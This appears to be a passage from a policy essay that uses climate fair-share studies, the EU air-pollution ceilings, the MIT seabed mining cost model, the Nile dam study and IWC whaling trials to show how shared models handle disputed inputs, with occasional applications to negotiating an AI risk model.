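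*Grandfathering* divides the budget by present emissions, so A gets 60 and B gets 40. Its defenders usually argue on practical grounds that a country with high emissions has more to cut.

*Historical responsibility* counts past emissions. If the two countries have already emitted 100 units, 80 of them from A, the total to divide is 200. A's 20% share is 40, but it has already used 80, so it gets −40 and B gets 140. A would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air or pay for extra cuts in B.

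Under the *ability to pay* principle, richer countries should cut more. Each country's share depends on its income per person and on how steeply the required cuts rise with income.

### Claims that exceed the budget

If countries A and B can each choose between equal shares per person and grandfathering, A will claim 60 and B will claim 80. Each can cite a published method, and neither claim looks impossible on its own. But together they add up to 140, which exceeds the budget of 100. The total doesn't show which country should give way, because each can blame the other's principle.

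One solution is to apply each country's preferred principle to a smaller budget. A wants 60% of the budget and B wants 80%, so reducing it from 100 to 71 makes their claims add up to about 100. The table shows how the outcome depends on which principles the countries may choose from.

| Principles allowed | A's claim | B's claim | Total | Smaller budget | A's final share | B's final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
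| Per person, grandfathering | 60 | 80 | 140 | 71 | 43 | 57 |
| Per person, grandfathering, historical | 60 | 140 | 200 | 29 | 17 | 83 |
| Per person, historical | 20 | 140 | 160 | 40 | 8 | 92 |

Allowing historical responsibility as a principle cuts A's final share from 43 to 17, even though A still uses grandfathering. Each country therefore has a reason to fight over which principles are allowed, as well as over which one it uses.

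The test works because the claims have to fit a known total, which most inputs to an AI risk model lack. If one state puts the chance of a successful attack at 2% and another at 10%, the sum means nothing. But if states divided a tolerable level of $150 million a year among their AI industries, anyone could check whether their claims added up to more than that.

### How much warming the preferred principles allow

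Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen ran this test on real countries. They began with a global emissions pathway that has a 66% chance of keeping warming below 2°C and a median warming of 1.7°C in 2100. They divided its emissions among countries in five ways, using the four principles above and Greenhouse Development Rights, which combines responsibility with ability to pay and exempts people below an income threshold. They then gave each country its share under whichever division allowed it the most emissions between 2010 and 2100.

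Adding up these allowances and running the total through a simple climate model gave median warming of 2.3°C. Starting from a 1.5°C pathway gave 2.0°C.

Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen next tightened the common goal until the claims fitted, each time subtracting half of the overshoot and recalculating. In the two-country example, the claims first exceed the budget of 100 by 40, so the budget falls by 20 to 80. The claims then total 112, which is 12 above the original budget, so the budget falls by another 6 to 74. It eventually settles at about 71. In the real world, they found, countries would have to calculate their shares as if the goal were 1.3°C to stay well below 2°C, or 1.1°C to reach 1.5°C. Letting each country choose its principle thus requires a common goal about 0.4°C tighter than the one countries want to meet.

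Countries' pledges for 2030 together allowed about the same emissions as the self-serving shares of the 2°C pathway. Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen call the match a coincidence, and it isn't evidence that governments set their pledges this way. The pledges of the G8 countries and China allowed more emissions than even the most generous of three principles (equal emissions per person, historical responsibility and ability to pay). China's and Russia's pledges were too weak under all five principles. This finding is stronger than the one about total emissions, because a government can't answer it by switching to another principle on the list.

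For each pledge, the study also estimated how much the world would warm if every country were equally ambitious, judging each country by whichever of those three principles was most lenient to it. India's pledge corresponded to 2.6°C, the European Union's to 3.2°C, Brazil's to 3.7°C, the United States' to 4°C and Japan's to 4.3°C. The pledges of China, Canada and Russia corresponded to more than 5.1°C, the top of the scale.

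These figures describe an early round of pledges, and a country with a weak pledge may still do more than it promised. India already seemed likely to exceed its pledge under existing policies, and China's emissions seemed likely to peak early. The study also left out emissions from land use, so it didn't count Brazil's progress in reducing deforestation.

These results also depended on which principles were included. To match the 2°C pathway under three of the principles, the United States would have had to deepen its pledge by 38 percentage points relative to its 2010 emissions, and China by 89. Under all five, the figures were about 30 and 77. The researchers left grandfathering out of their main national results because no country openly supports it. They left out Greenhouse Development Rights partly because it requires a forecast of each country's emissions without climate policy. They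 had used the RCP8.5 forecast, which gave Australia and Eastern Europe especially large allowances.

### Turning the range into a rating

Climate Action Tracker's *Fair share* explains how a widely used rating of countries' climate targets combines estimates based on rival principles. Its analysts collect estimates of each country's share from more than 40 studies and sort them into seven categories. Every category gets the same weight, however many studies it contains. The analysts then remove the most extreme 5% at each end to get the country's fair-share range.

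They rate a target by its position in that range, based on how much the world would warm if every government chose the same relative position in its own range. In the two-country example, A's range under equal shares and grandfathering runs from 20 to 60 and B's from 40 to 80. Together the two countries emit 140 if both choose the top of their ranges and 60 if both choose the bottom. To stay within 100, both can be no higher than halfway up, at 40 and 60. A target of 60 for A would therefore get a poor rating, although one principle supports it.

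The rating is "Insufficient" if warming would be between 2°C and 3°C, "Highly insufficient" between 3°C and 4°C, and "Critically insufficient" above that. Climate Action Tracker states that an "Insufficient" target may be fair by some approaches but won't keep warming below 2°C unless others do substantially more. A government can still quote the top of its range, but readers can see from the rating how much warming would result if every government did the same.

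In 2015 the District Court of The Hague ordered the Dutch government to cut emissions by at least the lowest figure in a range for developed countries, which the IPCC had based on 16 studies. This meant the judges didn't have to choose a principle. Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen think such rulings can push governments to do more, but warn that the world would miss the Paris goals if every court required only the lowest figure.

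### Objections to the list of principles

*Comment on cascading biases against poorer countries* (Kartha, Athanasiou and colleagues, 2018) criticises a 2017 study by Robiou du Pont and others that used the same five approaches. That study suggested that richer parties such as the European Union had made more equitable pledges than India and China. Kartha and colleagues reply that the choice of approaches largely determined this result. Grandfathering gives each person in the United States nine times the allowance of a person in India, where hundreds of millions lacked basic energy services.

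Grandfathering also affected approaches with other names. The 2017 study moved countries gradually from their present emissions toward equal shares per person or shares based on ability to pay. Kartha and colleagues calculate that, because global emissions have to fall quickly, nearly half of the remaining budget was divided according to present emissions. If half the budget in the two-country example were divided this way, A would get 40 under an approach whose name implies 20.

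The critics also complain that the study left out a category based on historical responsibility alone. The study took its categories from the IPCC, but the IPCC had taken them from a single paper, which warned that the literature covered only a small proportion of the possible approaches.

Dooley and colleagues extended the criticism to 16 studies and found that ten presented their methods as neutral or value-free. They argue that no division of the effort can be neutral, and that averaging contradictory principles produces nonsense. They see no meaningful midpoint between a method that guarantees poor people's basic needs and one that preserves rich countries' advantages. They accuse Climate Action Tracker of excluding whole ethical positions as statistical outliers. They want researchers to state their values openly and to inform the political debate without replacing it.

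Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen had already written that letting countries choose their principles did not mean endorsing moral subjectivism. They included grandfathering in part of their analysis because many rich countries' targets implicitly follow it. That is a good reason to include it when working out what countries' positions add up to, but not when judging what is fair. Leaving an unjust principle out of the first calculation would hide the fact that some countries rely on it. A table could include grandfathering in the column of a country that uses it but leave it out of the common reference set.

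Ritz (2022), in *Towards a Methodology for Specifying States' Mitigation Obligations*, defends Climate Action Tracker, arguing that the modeling tool behind its assessment offers the best available approach. Climate Action Tracker's analysts acknowledge that they don't yet quantify some views, such as fairness between generations.

### Countries' own reasons, and what the law supports

The Paris rules require countries to explain why their pledges are fair. In *National ‘fair shares’ in reducing greenhouse gas emissions*, Rajamani, Jeffery and colleagues (2021) counted the reasons given in 168 pledges submitted by the end of 2020 and checked them against principles of international environmental law.

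| Reason | Pledges citing it | Legal support |
|---|---|---|
| Small share of global emissions | 111 | Only for least developed countries and small island states |
| Emissions per person | 73 | Yes |
| Status as a least developed country or small island state | 61 | Yes |
| Progress on the country's own earlier effort | 55 | No |
| Historical responsibility | 37 | Yes |
| Income per person | 27 | Yes |
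| Consistency with the country's own targets | 26 | No |
| Emissions per unit of economic output | 24 | No |
| Year when emissions peak | 10 | No |
| Least-cost pathway | 8 | No |

The most common justification in national pledges is that the country produces a small share of global emissions. This can't work for every country that might use it, because a hundred countries that each produced 1% of emissions could all make the same argument, and then none would cut. Of the 111 pledges that cited a small share, 52 came from countries that were neither least developed nor small island states. Courts in Germany and the Netherlands have rejected the argument.

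Countries rarely use their stated reasons to calculate a fair share for themselves, let alone for others, so readers usually can't add up the shares they claim. Readers can still compare a country's pledge with the principle it publicly supports. Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen report that developed countries' pledges were often inconsistent with the principles those countries supported.

Rajamani and colleagues also removed studies that relied heavily on grandfathering or least cost. They argue that the climate treaties recognize that some countries already have high emissions, while others may need to emit more to escape poverty. They add that a country that bases its share on high past emissions would profit from its own wrong.

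This exclusion lowered the top of the range for the United States and Japan by only a few percent. If every state took the top of its remaining range, emissions in 2030 would still reach 63 billion tonnes, compared with 31.9 billion for a pathway to 1.8°C and 23.4 billion for one to 1.5°C. Every state would have to move 56% of the way down its range to meet the 1.8°C total, or 72% to meet the 1.5°C total. Germany, France and Britain would then have net-negative allowances in 2030, which they could meet partly by paying for cuts abroad.

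The legal test also leaves room for judgment. Rajamani and colleagues concede that environmental law doesn't directly support equal emissions per person, but they kept the principle because they found support for it in human rights law. Moving every state down its range by the same percentage is also a choice about fairness, since a state with a wider range gives up a larger part of its emissions.

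Countries that agree on a principle can still calculate different fair shares from it. A country's historical responsibility depends on the year from which emissions are counted, and an earlier year generally favors developing countries. *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets* lists other choices, including which population forecasts to use and how much to discount past emissions. That discount is an ethical input, much like the discount rate in the social cost of carbon. Practical guidance by Pelz (2025) identifies the stages at which a government makes such decisions, so that the government can explain them in its pledge.

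Some results hold despite these disagreements. *A principle-based framework to determine countries’ fair warming contributions* tests several ways of dividing a global warming budget and finds that between 84 and 90 countries had used up their share of the 1.5°C budget by 2021 under all of them. The list includes all major developed countries. Since the study took its principles from treaties and environmental law, a government that relies on grandfathering could still reject the whole list.

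### The World Court's opinion

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice (2025) issued a unanimous advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. The court named equity and common but differentiated responsibilities among the principles that guide how to interpret the law. According to IISD's *ICJ sets legal benchmark for climate action*, the judges treated 1.5°C as the primary agreed temperature goal and held that states' pledges must together be capable of meeting it.

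This gives the adding-up test a legal basis. A state can't fully defend its pledge by citing a principle that supports it if letting every state choose its own principle would lead to more than 1.5°C of warming. But the Court did not supply a formula for dividing the effort, so states can agree that the total is too high and still disagree about who should cut more. The opinion isn't binding, although Chatham House's *The ICJ’s climate ruling* (2025) calls its legal significance "far from symbolic". A commentary on ReliefWeb expresses concern that the Court's interpretation limits how countries can argue for equity and could entrench existing inequalities.

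Governments have been slow to accept a common formula in the related dispute over climate finance, the money that richer countries provide to poorer ones. After the opinion, Bansard, who leads the Earth Negotiations Bulletin team, reported that some countries used fair-share figures internally to judge their own contributions, but that provider countries of all types still strongly opposed setting shares multilaterally. While countries keep those figures private, other governments can't check whether the contributions each considers fair would add up to enough.

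## Shared models in negotiations on air pollution, seabed mining and the Nile dam

In the talks on European air pollution, governments gave their forecasts to an outside institute, whereas some governments keep their fair-share figures private. The institute ran the forecasts through one model and published the results beside those of a common forecast. This is closer to the safeguard proposed for AI than any of the climate examples. Delegates negotiating the rules for seabed mining also shared a model, but they could try a number without adopting it as their own. In the dispute over Ethiopia's Nile dam, three governments commissioned a joint study and then couldn't agree on what to put into it.

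### One model for Europe's air

In 2001 the European Union set a ceiling on each member state's emissions of four air pollutants. When the European Commission began work on new ceilings for 2020, it relied on calculations by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna.

Amann, Bertok and colleagues (2006), in *Baseline scenarios for the revision of the NEC Emission Ceilings Directive*, describe the institute's RAINS model, which follows pollution from its sources to its effects on people and ecosystems. For each activity, such as burning coal in power plants, the model calculates:

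*emissions = amount of activity × emissions per unit with a given control × share of the activity that has the control*

Suppose a country burns 100 units of coal, and each unit releases 10 tonnes of sulfur dioxide without a filter and 1 tonne with one. If 80 units go to plants with filters, those release 80 tonnes and the other 20 units release 200, for a total of 280 tonnes. RAINS adds up such figures, estimates where the pollution travels and what the controls cost, and helps analysts find the cheapest way to meet an environmental goal. Its successor, GAINS, adds greenhouse gases and options such as changing fuels.

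The model takes the amount of activity as an outside input, and a government usually knows more about its own power plants and farms than IIASA does. Between March and November 2005, IIASA met separately with experts from 21 member states and Norway to check its data on each country. It made the minutes available to the others involved and put the model's inputs online.

Some differences remained. RAINS counts emissions from all the fuel sold in a country, whereas Luxembourg counted only emissions from fuel used within its borders. The two totals can differ a lot where many foreign drivers fill their tanks.

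### What the national projections added up to

The Commission asked every government for an official energy projection to 2020. Each projection had to reflect national policy, include the measures needed to meet the country's Kyoto Protocol target, and assume that the Kyoto limits would at least stay in place until 2020.

By June 2007, 23 of the 27 member states had responded. For the other four, IIASA used results from PRIMES, an energy model run by the National Technical University of Athens. *Updated baseline projections for the revision of the National Emission Ceilings Directive* (Amann, Asman and colleagues, 2007) compared the national projections with a common PRIMES projection called the Coherent scenario.

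| EU in 2020 | National projections | Coherent scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emissions | 4,527 million tonnes | 3,436 million tonnes |
| Change from Kyoto base year | 0% | −24% |
| Coal use | 11,948 petajoules | 3,996 petajoules |
| Annual cost of air pollution controls | €79.8 billion | €68.9 billion |
| Years of life lost to fine particles | 150 million | 127 million |

Under the national projections, sulfur dioxide emissions were 68% higher, nitrogen oxides 19% higher and fine particles 14% higher. Two-thirds of the extra cost was in power generation, mainly because governments expected to burn three times as much coal and would have to clean up the smoke. These costs cover only pollution controls and leave out the cost of replacing coal plants, so they don't show that the Coherent scenario was cheaper overall.

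The main disagreement was about climate policy. The economic growth forecasts that governments supplied were mostly close to the common ones. But the national projections kept carbon dioxide emissions at about their base-year level, while EU leaders had agreed in March 2007 to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020. Most governments had sent their figures before the leaders agreed on the target, so the gap isn't evidence of bad faith.

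Germany and Spain together account for about a third of the gap. Spain expected its emissions to be 98% above the base year, compared with 24% in the Coherent scenario. Sweden's two figures were only 3 million tonnes apart.

The national projections may also have conflicted with one another. Together they implied that the EU's net electricity imports would rise by about 80% and its use of natural gas by 46%. A country can import electricity only if another has some to sell, and governments that expect different gas prices can't all be right. Amann and colleagues couldn't test for such conflicts because the governments hadn't supplied enough detail about their assumptions.

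### Checks against other figures and commitments

Readers of the 2006 report by Amann and colleagues could compare some governments' energy projections with the carbon dioxide forecasts those governments had sent to the UN climate convention. Britain's figures were almost identical. The Czech energy projection implied 123 million tonnes in 2020, compared with 101 million in the country's submission. Hungary's implied 68 million, compared with 80 million in its submission. IIASA had calculated the emissions from the energy figures itself, so some of the differences may come from its method.

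The projections could also embarrass a government by making it appear to admit that it would break EU law. In 11 of 25 countries, projected nitrogen oxide emissions in 2010 exceeded the existing ceiling by more than 25%, but the projections left out any measures not yet put into legislation.

The Netherlands was projected to emit 67,000 tonnes of sulfur dioxide in 2010, against a ceiling of 50,000. In the next year's report, Amann and colleagues explain that they adjusted that projection so that the country could meet its ceiling, based on a program the Dutch government had sent to the Commission. The comparison with the ceiling may have prompted the adjustment.

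### How the common projection replaced the national ones

The Coherent scenario had its own weaknesses. It started from a 2003 baseline and predated the leaders' decision. Renewable sources supplied only 17% of its energy in 2020, short of the leaders' 20% target. It also assumed that consumers would become less wary of new technology and use energy more sensibly. Because the Commission had funded the work, a skeptical government could have called the scenario the Commission's own input set rather than a neutral reference.

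Even so, in *National Emission Ceilings for 2020 based on the 2008 Climate & Energy Package*, Amann, Bertok and colleagues (2008) calculated new ceilings from a common projection and did not directly use the national energy projections. The common projection came from the PRIMES model and met the targets of the package of climate and energy laws that the Commission had proposed in January 2008. The team estimated that meeting the air quality goals would cost an extra €1.5 billion a year.

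They kept the governments' farm projections, although agriculture accounted for almost half of that extra cost. One likely reason is that the leaders had set energy targets that contradicted the national energy projections, but no comparable targets for livestock.

IIASA (2010) again calculated ceilings from two energy projections, but neither came from the governments. AirClim's *New analysis of national emissions ceilings* reports that the Commission had obtained both from PRIMES. Only one met the EU's renewable energy target. Governments that preferred their own energy forecasts could no longer see ceilings based on them among the main results.

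The common projections were also harder to check in one respect. Anyone could look up the data in GAINS, but critics complained that the analysis behind the Commission's climate package used proprietary data and formulas. An AI operator that replaced the states' inputs with a common set would need to publish its reasons for choosing that set. Otherwise, states could fairly say that it had only hidden the choices.

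Inputs supplied for one negotiation can also be reused in another. According to IIASA's *EU Climate Energy Package*, the Commission needed to know how cheaply each country could cut greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide so that it could divide the EU's climate effort. IIASA started from the projections that governments had supplied in 2006 for the air pollution talks. A government that had picked a figure to suit one negotiation could have been stuck with it in another. This risk might encourage governments to submit honest inputs, but it might also discourage them from submitting any.

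A state that submits no inputs still needs a column in the results table. When negotiators revised the Gothenburg Protocol, a wider treaty on air pollution, IIASA again asked for national scenarios. *National baseline activity projections for the revision of the Gothenburg Protocol* (Amann 2009) lists France, Germany and Poland among the countries still represented by a PRIMES projection. These countries may have been late or content with the default. But a default also lets a government compare it with its own projection in private, and submit its own only when that helps its case.

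### A cost model for mines that did not exist

Parts of the deep seabed are covered with lumps of rock that contain nickel, copper and cobalt. At the UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, which met from 1973 to 1982, governments had to decide how much mining companies should pay a new international authority. Developing countries wanted high payments, and the industrial countries whose companies hoped to mine wanted low ones. Nobody knew how much the companies could afford, because none had ever run a seabed mine commercially.

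In 1978 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) led by J. D. Nyhart, a professor of ocean engineering and management, published a cost model of a seabed mine. The model covered an imaginary project from exploration through construction to metal sales, and calculated its rate of return. A delegate could propose a fee, a royalty or a share of profits and see how the return changed.

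The result depended heavily on disputed inputs. Suppose a mine costs $1 billion to build, sells $400 million of metal a year and spends $200 million a year to operate. Its annual profit is 20% of the investment. If metal prices are 25% lower, sales fall to $300 million and profit halves to 10%. People who agreed on the return could still disagree about whether it was high enough. A mine that returns 15% can afford a fee if investors will settle for 12%, but not if they insist on 18%.

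Roger Fisher and William Ury describe the model's effect in their negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*. India had proposed an initial fee of $60 million per site, and the United States wanted none. The model indicated that the fee would make mining nearly impossible, because companies would have to pay it five years before they earned anything. At a required return of 15%, $60 million paid at the start has to bring in about $120 million five years later. India's representative said he would reconsider. The model also indicated that companies could afford some initial fee, and the Americans, who had got most of their information from mining companies, changed their position.

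The parties had grounds to distrust the model. It came from an American university through a research program that the US government funded. The companies that knew most about the costs stood to gain if regulators thought mining unprofitable. There was no working mine to check the estimates against. Fisher and Ury write that the parties only gradually came to accept the model as objective.

*The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1982) examines four negotiations that used models and argues that a model can help when it appears independent and credible. Opponents can then test proposals on "artificial common ground". They can also change position in response to the model's results, which is easier than conceding to the other side. Sebenius had served on the US delegation, so he was not a detached observer.

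He also argues that a model can help parties find terms that accommodate their differences. The 1982 treaty did this for seabed mining. A company could choose an arrangement under which the authority's share of the proceeds rose with the mine's return on investment, from 35% to 50% in the early years and from 40% to 70% later. Governments didn't have to agree on a metal price, because one that expected high profits could anticipate large payments, while one that expected low profits knew that the terms would be gentler if it was right. Negotiators on AI could do the same where they can measure the disputed input later, for instance by agreeing to tighten controls if confirmed attacks exceed a set number.

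The model had less influence on disagreements about principle. *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (Sebenius 1984) analyzes both the agreement on mining finance and the American rejection of the final treaty. The Reagan administration objected, among other things, to limits on production and to rules requiring companies to share their technology. Sebenius had warned in the earlier article that models may be irrelevant when values or ideologies clash. Broadus and Hoagland (1984) found it somewhat ironic that the economic prospects for seabed mining were crumbling while these objections held up agreement.

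Unlike parties under the proposal for AI, delegates using the MIT model could ask what would happen if nickel prices fell by a quarter without claiming that prices would fall. If their governments had first had to publish an official forecast, the delegates might have found it harder to drop a position that the model undermined.

### A Nile study that stopped at the planning stage

Ethiopia began building the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile in 2011. Egypt, which lies downstream and depends on the river, feared that it would lose water, especially while Ethiopia filled the reservoir. Egypt, Ethiopia and Sudan agreed to have outside consultants study the dam's effects. ENR's *Tripartite Talks on Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam Collapse* reports that they picked two French firms, BRL and Artelia, in 2015.

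The firms first had to write an inception report, which sets out a study's methods and data. The three water ministers met in Cairo in November 2017 to approve it, but only Egypt did, according to Enterprise's *Sudan, Ethiopia refuse to ratify GERD impact studies* (2017). Sudan's minister told reporters that the main objection was to the baseline data, from which any study of the dam's operation would start (Sudan Tribune, 2017).

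The baseline, the situation with which the study compares the dam's effects, also involved a dispute about rights. RANE's *Egypt Girds Itself for a Loss of Power Over the Nile* (2017) describes a 1959 agreement between Egypt and Sudan that gives Egypt 55.5 billion cubic meters of water a year and Sudan 18.5 billion. Ethiopia wasn't a party to the agreement and has never recognized it. Egypt and Sudan also cite a 1902 treaty that they say gives them a veto over upstream projects, but Ethiopia considers the treaty invalid because Ethiopian institutions never properly approved it.

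Ethiopia later told the UN Security Council (2020) that the studies had stalled because Egypt insisted on using "historic rights and current use" as the baseline. This is one side's account, though it fits Egypt's approval of the report.

Sudan's position was less predictable. It benefits from the 1959 agreement, but the Carnegie Endowment (2017) reports that it had moved to Ethiopia's side because it expected the dam to help its farms and had agreed to buy Ethiopian electricity. Sudan also accused Egypt of taking more than its share of the river, while Egypt said it was only using water that Sudan didn't need. A baseline of current use would therefore favor Egypt over both Sudan and Ethiopia. Climate Diplomacy's *Disputes over the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam (GERD)* says Sudan will probably need more than its 1959 share, which could give it a reason to renegotiate.

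### Three baselines for the same water

Suppose Egypt uses 60 billion cubic meters a year and Sudan uses 14 billion. In a year when Ethiopia is filling the reservoir, 70 billion reaches them instead of 74 billion. Sudan takes its usual 14 billion, leaving 56 billion for Egypt. The 1959 shares in the table are real, but the other figures are invented.

| Baseline | Egypt's baseline | Egypt's gain or loss | Sudan's baseline | Sudan's gain or loss |
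|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 shares | 55.5 | +0.5 | 18.5 | −4.5 |
| Current use | 60 | −4 | 14 | 0 |
| New division with 8 for Ethiopia | 50 | +6 | 16 | −2 |

The river's flow is the same in every row, but the dam harms Egypt in only one. Sudan receives less than its 1959 share, though it gets as much water as before. The consultants could have produced all three rows with little more effort than one.

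In a real study, the baseline would also affect the simulation, because the consultants have to assume how much water Sudan will take in later years. If Sudan takes its full 18.5 billion cubic metres, Egypt gets only 51.5 billion. Egypt could then blame the dam for a shortage that Sudan's farms had partly caused. This is another reason to run several baselines, which would show how much the results depend on that assumption.

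Running every baseline might therefore have solved the technical problem, but the governments may still have objected to some rows being included at all. Ethiopia had never recognized the 1959 agreement, and could fear that a row for the 1959 shares in a joint study would make that agreement seem a normal standard for judging its dam. Egypt could object to a row for a new division of the water, because it would suggest that Egypt's existing share was open to negotiation.

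### Whether a printed baseline concedes a claim

This fear has some basis in international law, where a state's failure to object to a published document can later count against it. In 1962 the International Court of Justice ruled that the temple of Preah Vihear belonged to Cambodia, largely because Thailand had failed for decades to object to a French map that put the temple on the Cambodian side.

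The case also suggests a remedy, because Thailand's mistake was to stay silent. Governments often add a clause saying that an agreement doesn't affect their legal claims. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has let countries with rival territorial claims cooperate on this basis for decades. The Nile study could have said that no baseline implied a right to water, and each government could have recorded its objections. That would probably have dealt with most of the legal risk, although an Egyptian or Ethiopian newspaper could still have printed only the row of results it preferred.

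The consultants could also have left rights out and reported only the flow with and without the dam. In the example, the dam reduces the flow by 4 billion cubic meters in that year, whoever owns the water. International Crisis Group's *Bridging the Gap* (2019) proposed a similar separation for the talks. The countries would first agree on how to fill the reservoir without harming those downstream, and negotiate over sharing the river later. They would still have needed to define harm, so the separation could not have been complete.

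A plausibility rating, the remedy for unequal evidence, would not have helped much, because neither Egypt nor Ethiopia would have let consultants rate its legal claims. Ethiopia also needed a compromise less than Egypt did, since it could keep building the dam while the study stalled. A year after the Cairo meeting, BRL and the Dutch institute Deltares threatened to withdraw if the three countries kept disputing the consultants' reports (Enterprise, *GERD consultants threaten to withdraw from study*, 2018). Ethiopia inaugurated the dam in September 2025.

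### Who ran each model and what states risked

| | European air pollution | Seabed mining | Nile dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the model | IIASA, for the European Commission | A university team | Consultants hired by the three governments |
| Whose inputs | Mostly the governments' own | The team's, which delegates could vary | The consultants', subject to approval by all three governments |
| Who could see them | Anyone, online | Delegates and readers of the MIT report | The three governments |
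| What a state risked | Appearing to miss its targets | Losing an argument about fees | Weakening its claim to the river |

The consultants on the Nile were at least as independent as the MIT team, which came from a country with a large stake in the result, so independence can't explain why the seabed model succeeded and the Nile study stalled. The approval rule probably matters more. Each Nile government could block the study by rejecting its inputs, whereas a European government that disliked the common projection couldn't prevent IIASA from running it. Similarly, a delegate at the seabed talks who ignored the MIT model couldn't stop opponents from using it.

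The consequences of being wrong also differed. If Spain's energy forecast turned out too high, Spain could revise it the next year without giving up anything it owned, but Egypt couldn't treat its share of the Nile as an estimate. Some inputs to an AI risk model, such as the number of attackers or the rate at which systems improve, can be revised like Spain's forecast. But the model also needs a baseline, and a state that accepts today's systems as the baseline may seem to accept that they can stay in use. Negotiators might get more candid estimates of attackers and damage if they agreed in advance that the choice of baseline doesn't decide which systems are allowed.

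## Whaling limits tested against every rival hypothesis

Scientists at the International Whaling Commission (IWC) have argued for decades about how many separate populations, or stocks, of minke whales live off Japan. Unlike the Nile governments, they can go ahead with the analysis without agreeing on this input, because they only need a rule for setting catches that works acceptably under each rival hypothesis. But they do have to grade how plausible each hypothesis is, and this grading has caused much of the difficulty.

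### A catch rule for an unknown number of stocks

In 1982 the IWC set commercial catch limits at zero, a ban known as the moratorium. The main reason given was the lack of a sound scientific basis for setting safe limits. The IWC's Scientific Committee then developed the Revised Management Procedure (RMP) for baleen whales, the filter feeders that include minke and blue whales.

Japan's RMP Team's *Catch limits for western North Pacific sei, Bryde's and common minke whales* (2019) describes the core of the procedure, a formula called the Catch Limit Algorithm. The algorithm calculates a limit from past catches and estimates of whale numbers based on sighting surveys. The limit is zero if the estimated population is below 54% of carrying capacity, the number of whales the area could support without hunting. If a limit is too high at first, later surveys should find fewer whales and bring it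 down.

The scientists André Punt and Greg Donovan pointed out in 2007 that this formula could set safe limits for any baleen whales on their feeding grounds if the stock structure was known perfectly, which it rarely is. Suppose 10,000 whales feed off a coast and whalers may take 100 a year, or 1%. If 2,000 of the whales belong to a separate coastal stock and the whalers hunt close to port, taking only from that stock, the same catch removes 5% of it every year.

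The committee therefore tests catch rules by simulation. It lists the hypotheses that fit the data and builds a computer model of the whales for each one. It also lists *variants* of the catch rule, which use the same formula but divide the ocean into areas differently. Each variant then sets catches for 100 simulated years under each hypothesis. Its only inputs are catch records and imperfect survey results, so it has to work without the true number of stocks.

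The IWC's *Report of the Sub-Committee on Implementation Reviews and Simulation Trials* (2020) explains that the committee judges the results by comparing each simulated stock with a single isolated stock in similar conditions. The formula sets catches for the isolated stock at a strict and a lenient setting. In the developers' standard simulations, the median population after 100 years is 72% of carrying capacity at the strict setting and 60% at the lenient one.

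The committee grades each variant by the population level that only 5% of simulations fall below. Suppose that for the isolated stock this level is 50% of carrying capacity at the strict setting and 40% at the lenient one. A variant that scores 55% is "acceptable", one that scores 45% is "borderline", and one that scores 35% is normally "unacceptable". A variant can also earn a better grade on a second measure, which tracks how far whaling depresses the population at its worst point.

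The plausibility of a hypothesis determines how much a bad result matters. Trials of low-plausibility hypotheses do not count. If plausibility is high, one unacceptable result rules a variant out. If it is medium, the committee has more latitude, and may consider allowing the variant only alongside research to resolve the doubt. When scientists can't agree on a grade, the hypothesis counts as medium plausibility under the committee's guidelines.

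### Three rounds of minke whale trials

Scientists broadly agree that at least two stocks of minke whales live around Japan. The J stock lives mainly in the Sea of Japan and the O stock mainly in the Pacific and the Sea of Okhotsk. Scientists disagree about whether the Pacific side has further stocks, especially a small one near the coast, where Japan's coastal whalers want to hunt.

| Review | Rival hypotheses about the Pacific side | Plausibility | Result |
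|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–2003 | Little or no division (two versions); two or three stocks (two versions) | All high | 2 of 6 variants passed under every hypothesis |
| 2013 | One O stock (two versions); separate coastal and offshore O stocks | All medium | 6 of 11 variants passed, and 4 more might have with research |
| 2019 | One O stock (two versions); an extra coastal stock | High for the first two, none for the third | Trials still in preparation when Japan left |

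Pastene and Hatanaka describe the first round from Japan's side in *A brief background of the RMP Implementations*. Both worked at the Institute of Cetacean Research in Tokyo, which holds Japan's data on whale genetics. They report that the hypotheses with little division into stocks rested largely on Japanese research, while US and Australian scientists were behind those with more stocks. Japanese scientists ran a statistical comparison that gave the hypotheses with more stocks low plausibility, but other members disputed the method. The committee graded all four hypotheses as high plausibility to finish a review that had already lasted ten years.

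Every variant passed under the two hypotheses that Japan's scientists favored. Variant 6, the most productive, allowed a median catch of 153 whales a year in one of these trials, including whales killed by accident. Most of the catch could come from coastal waters. Only Variants 1 and 5 passed under all four hypotheses. With three Pacific stocks, Variant 5 allowed 151 whales, but most of them were far offshore, where the small coastal boats couldn't hunt.

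Most committee members recommended Variant 5, while others wanted Variant 6. Pastene and Hatanaka conclude that the review was useless for management because the committee had failed to grade the hypotheses scientifically. But the method had met its own standard by finding a rule that was safe whichever side was right. The objection was that this rule put most of the whales out of the coastal whalers' reach.

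In 2013 the committee again couldn't agree on the grades, and this time it treated all the hypotheses as medium. The IWC's *Report of the First Intersessional Workshop on the Implementation Review* (2020) records that some members noticed that all but two of the unacceptable trials assumed the hypothesis with separate coastal and offshore O stocks. The trials showed which input mattered most, as a swap test does.

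This made it worthwhile to look for evidence about that input, and geneticists found some by matching parents with their offspring. By 2019 they had identified 40 pairs in the O stock. Several pairs had one whale near the coast and the other far offshore, which contradicted the boundary assumed in 2013. The committee dropped that version of the hypothesis.

A different genetic analysis soon suggested another coastal stock. Japanese scientists replied that the supposed stock was a mixture of J and O whales. The parent-offspring pairs didn't clearly favor either side. One coastal area had more pairs than expected by chance, and six of the seven parents came from the genetic groups found mainly near the coast. The committee graded the two older hypotheses high and left the new one ungraded until it knew how well the model fitted the data.

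### How disputes move from inputs to grades

A variant has to pass under each hypothesis separately, so adding a plausible hypothesis can remove options but can't restore any. A longer list therefore favors governments that want less whaling. The procedure resembles a worst-case rule, except that the grades determine which cases count and how much.

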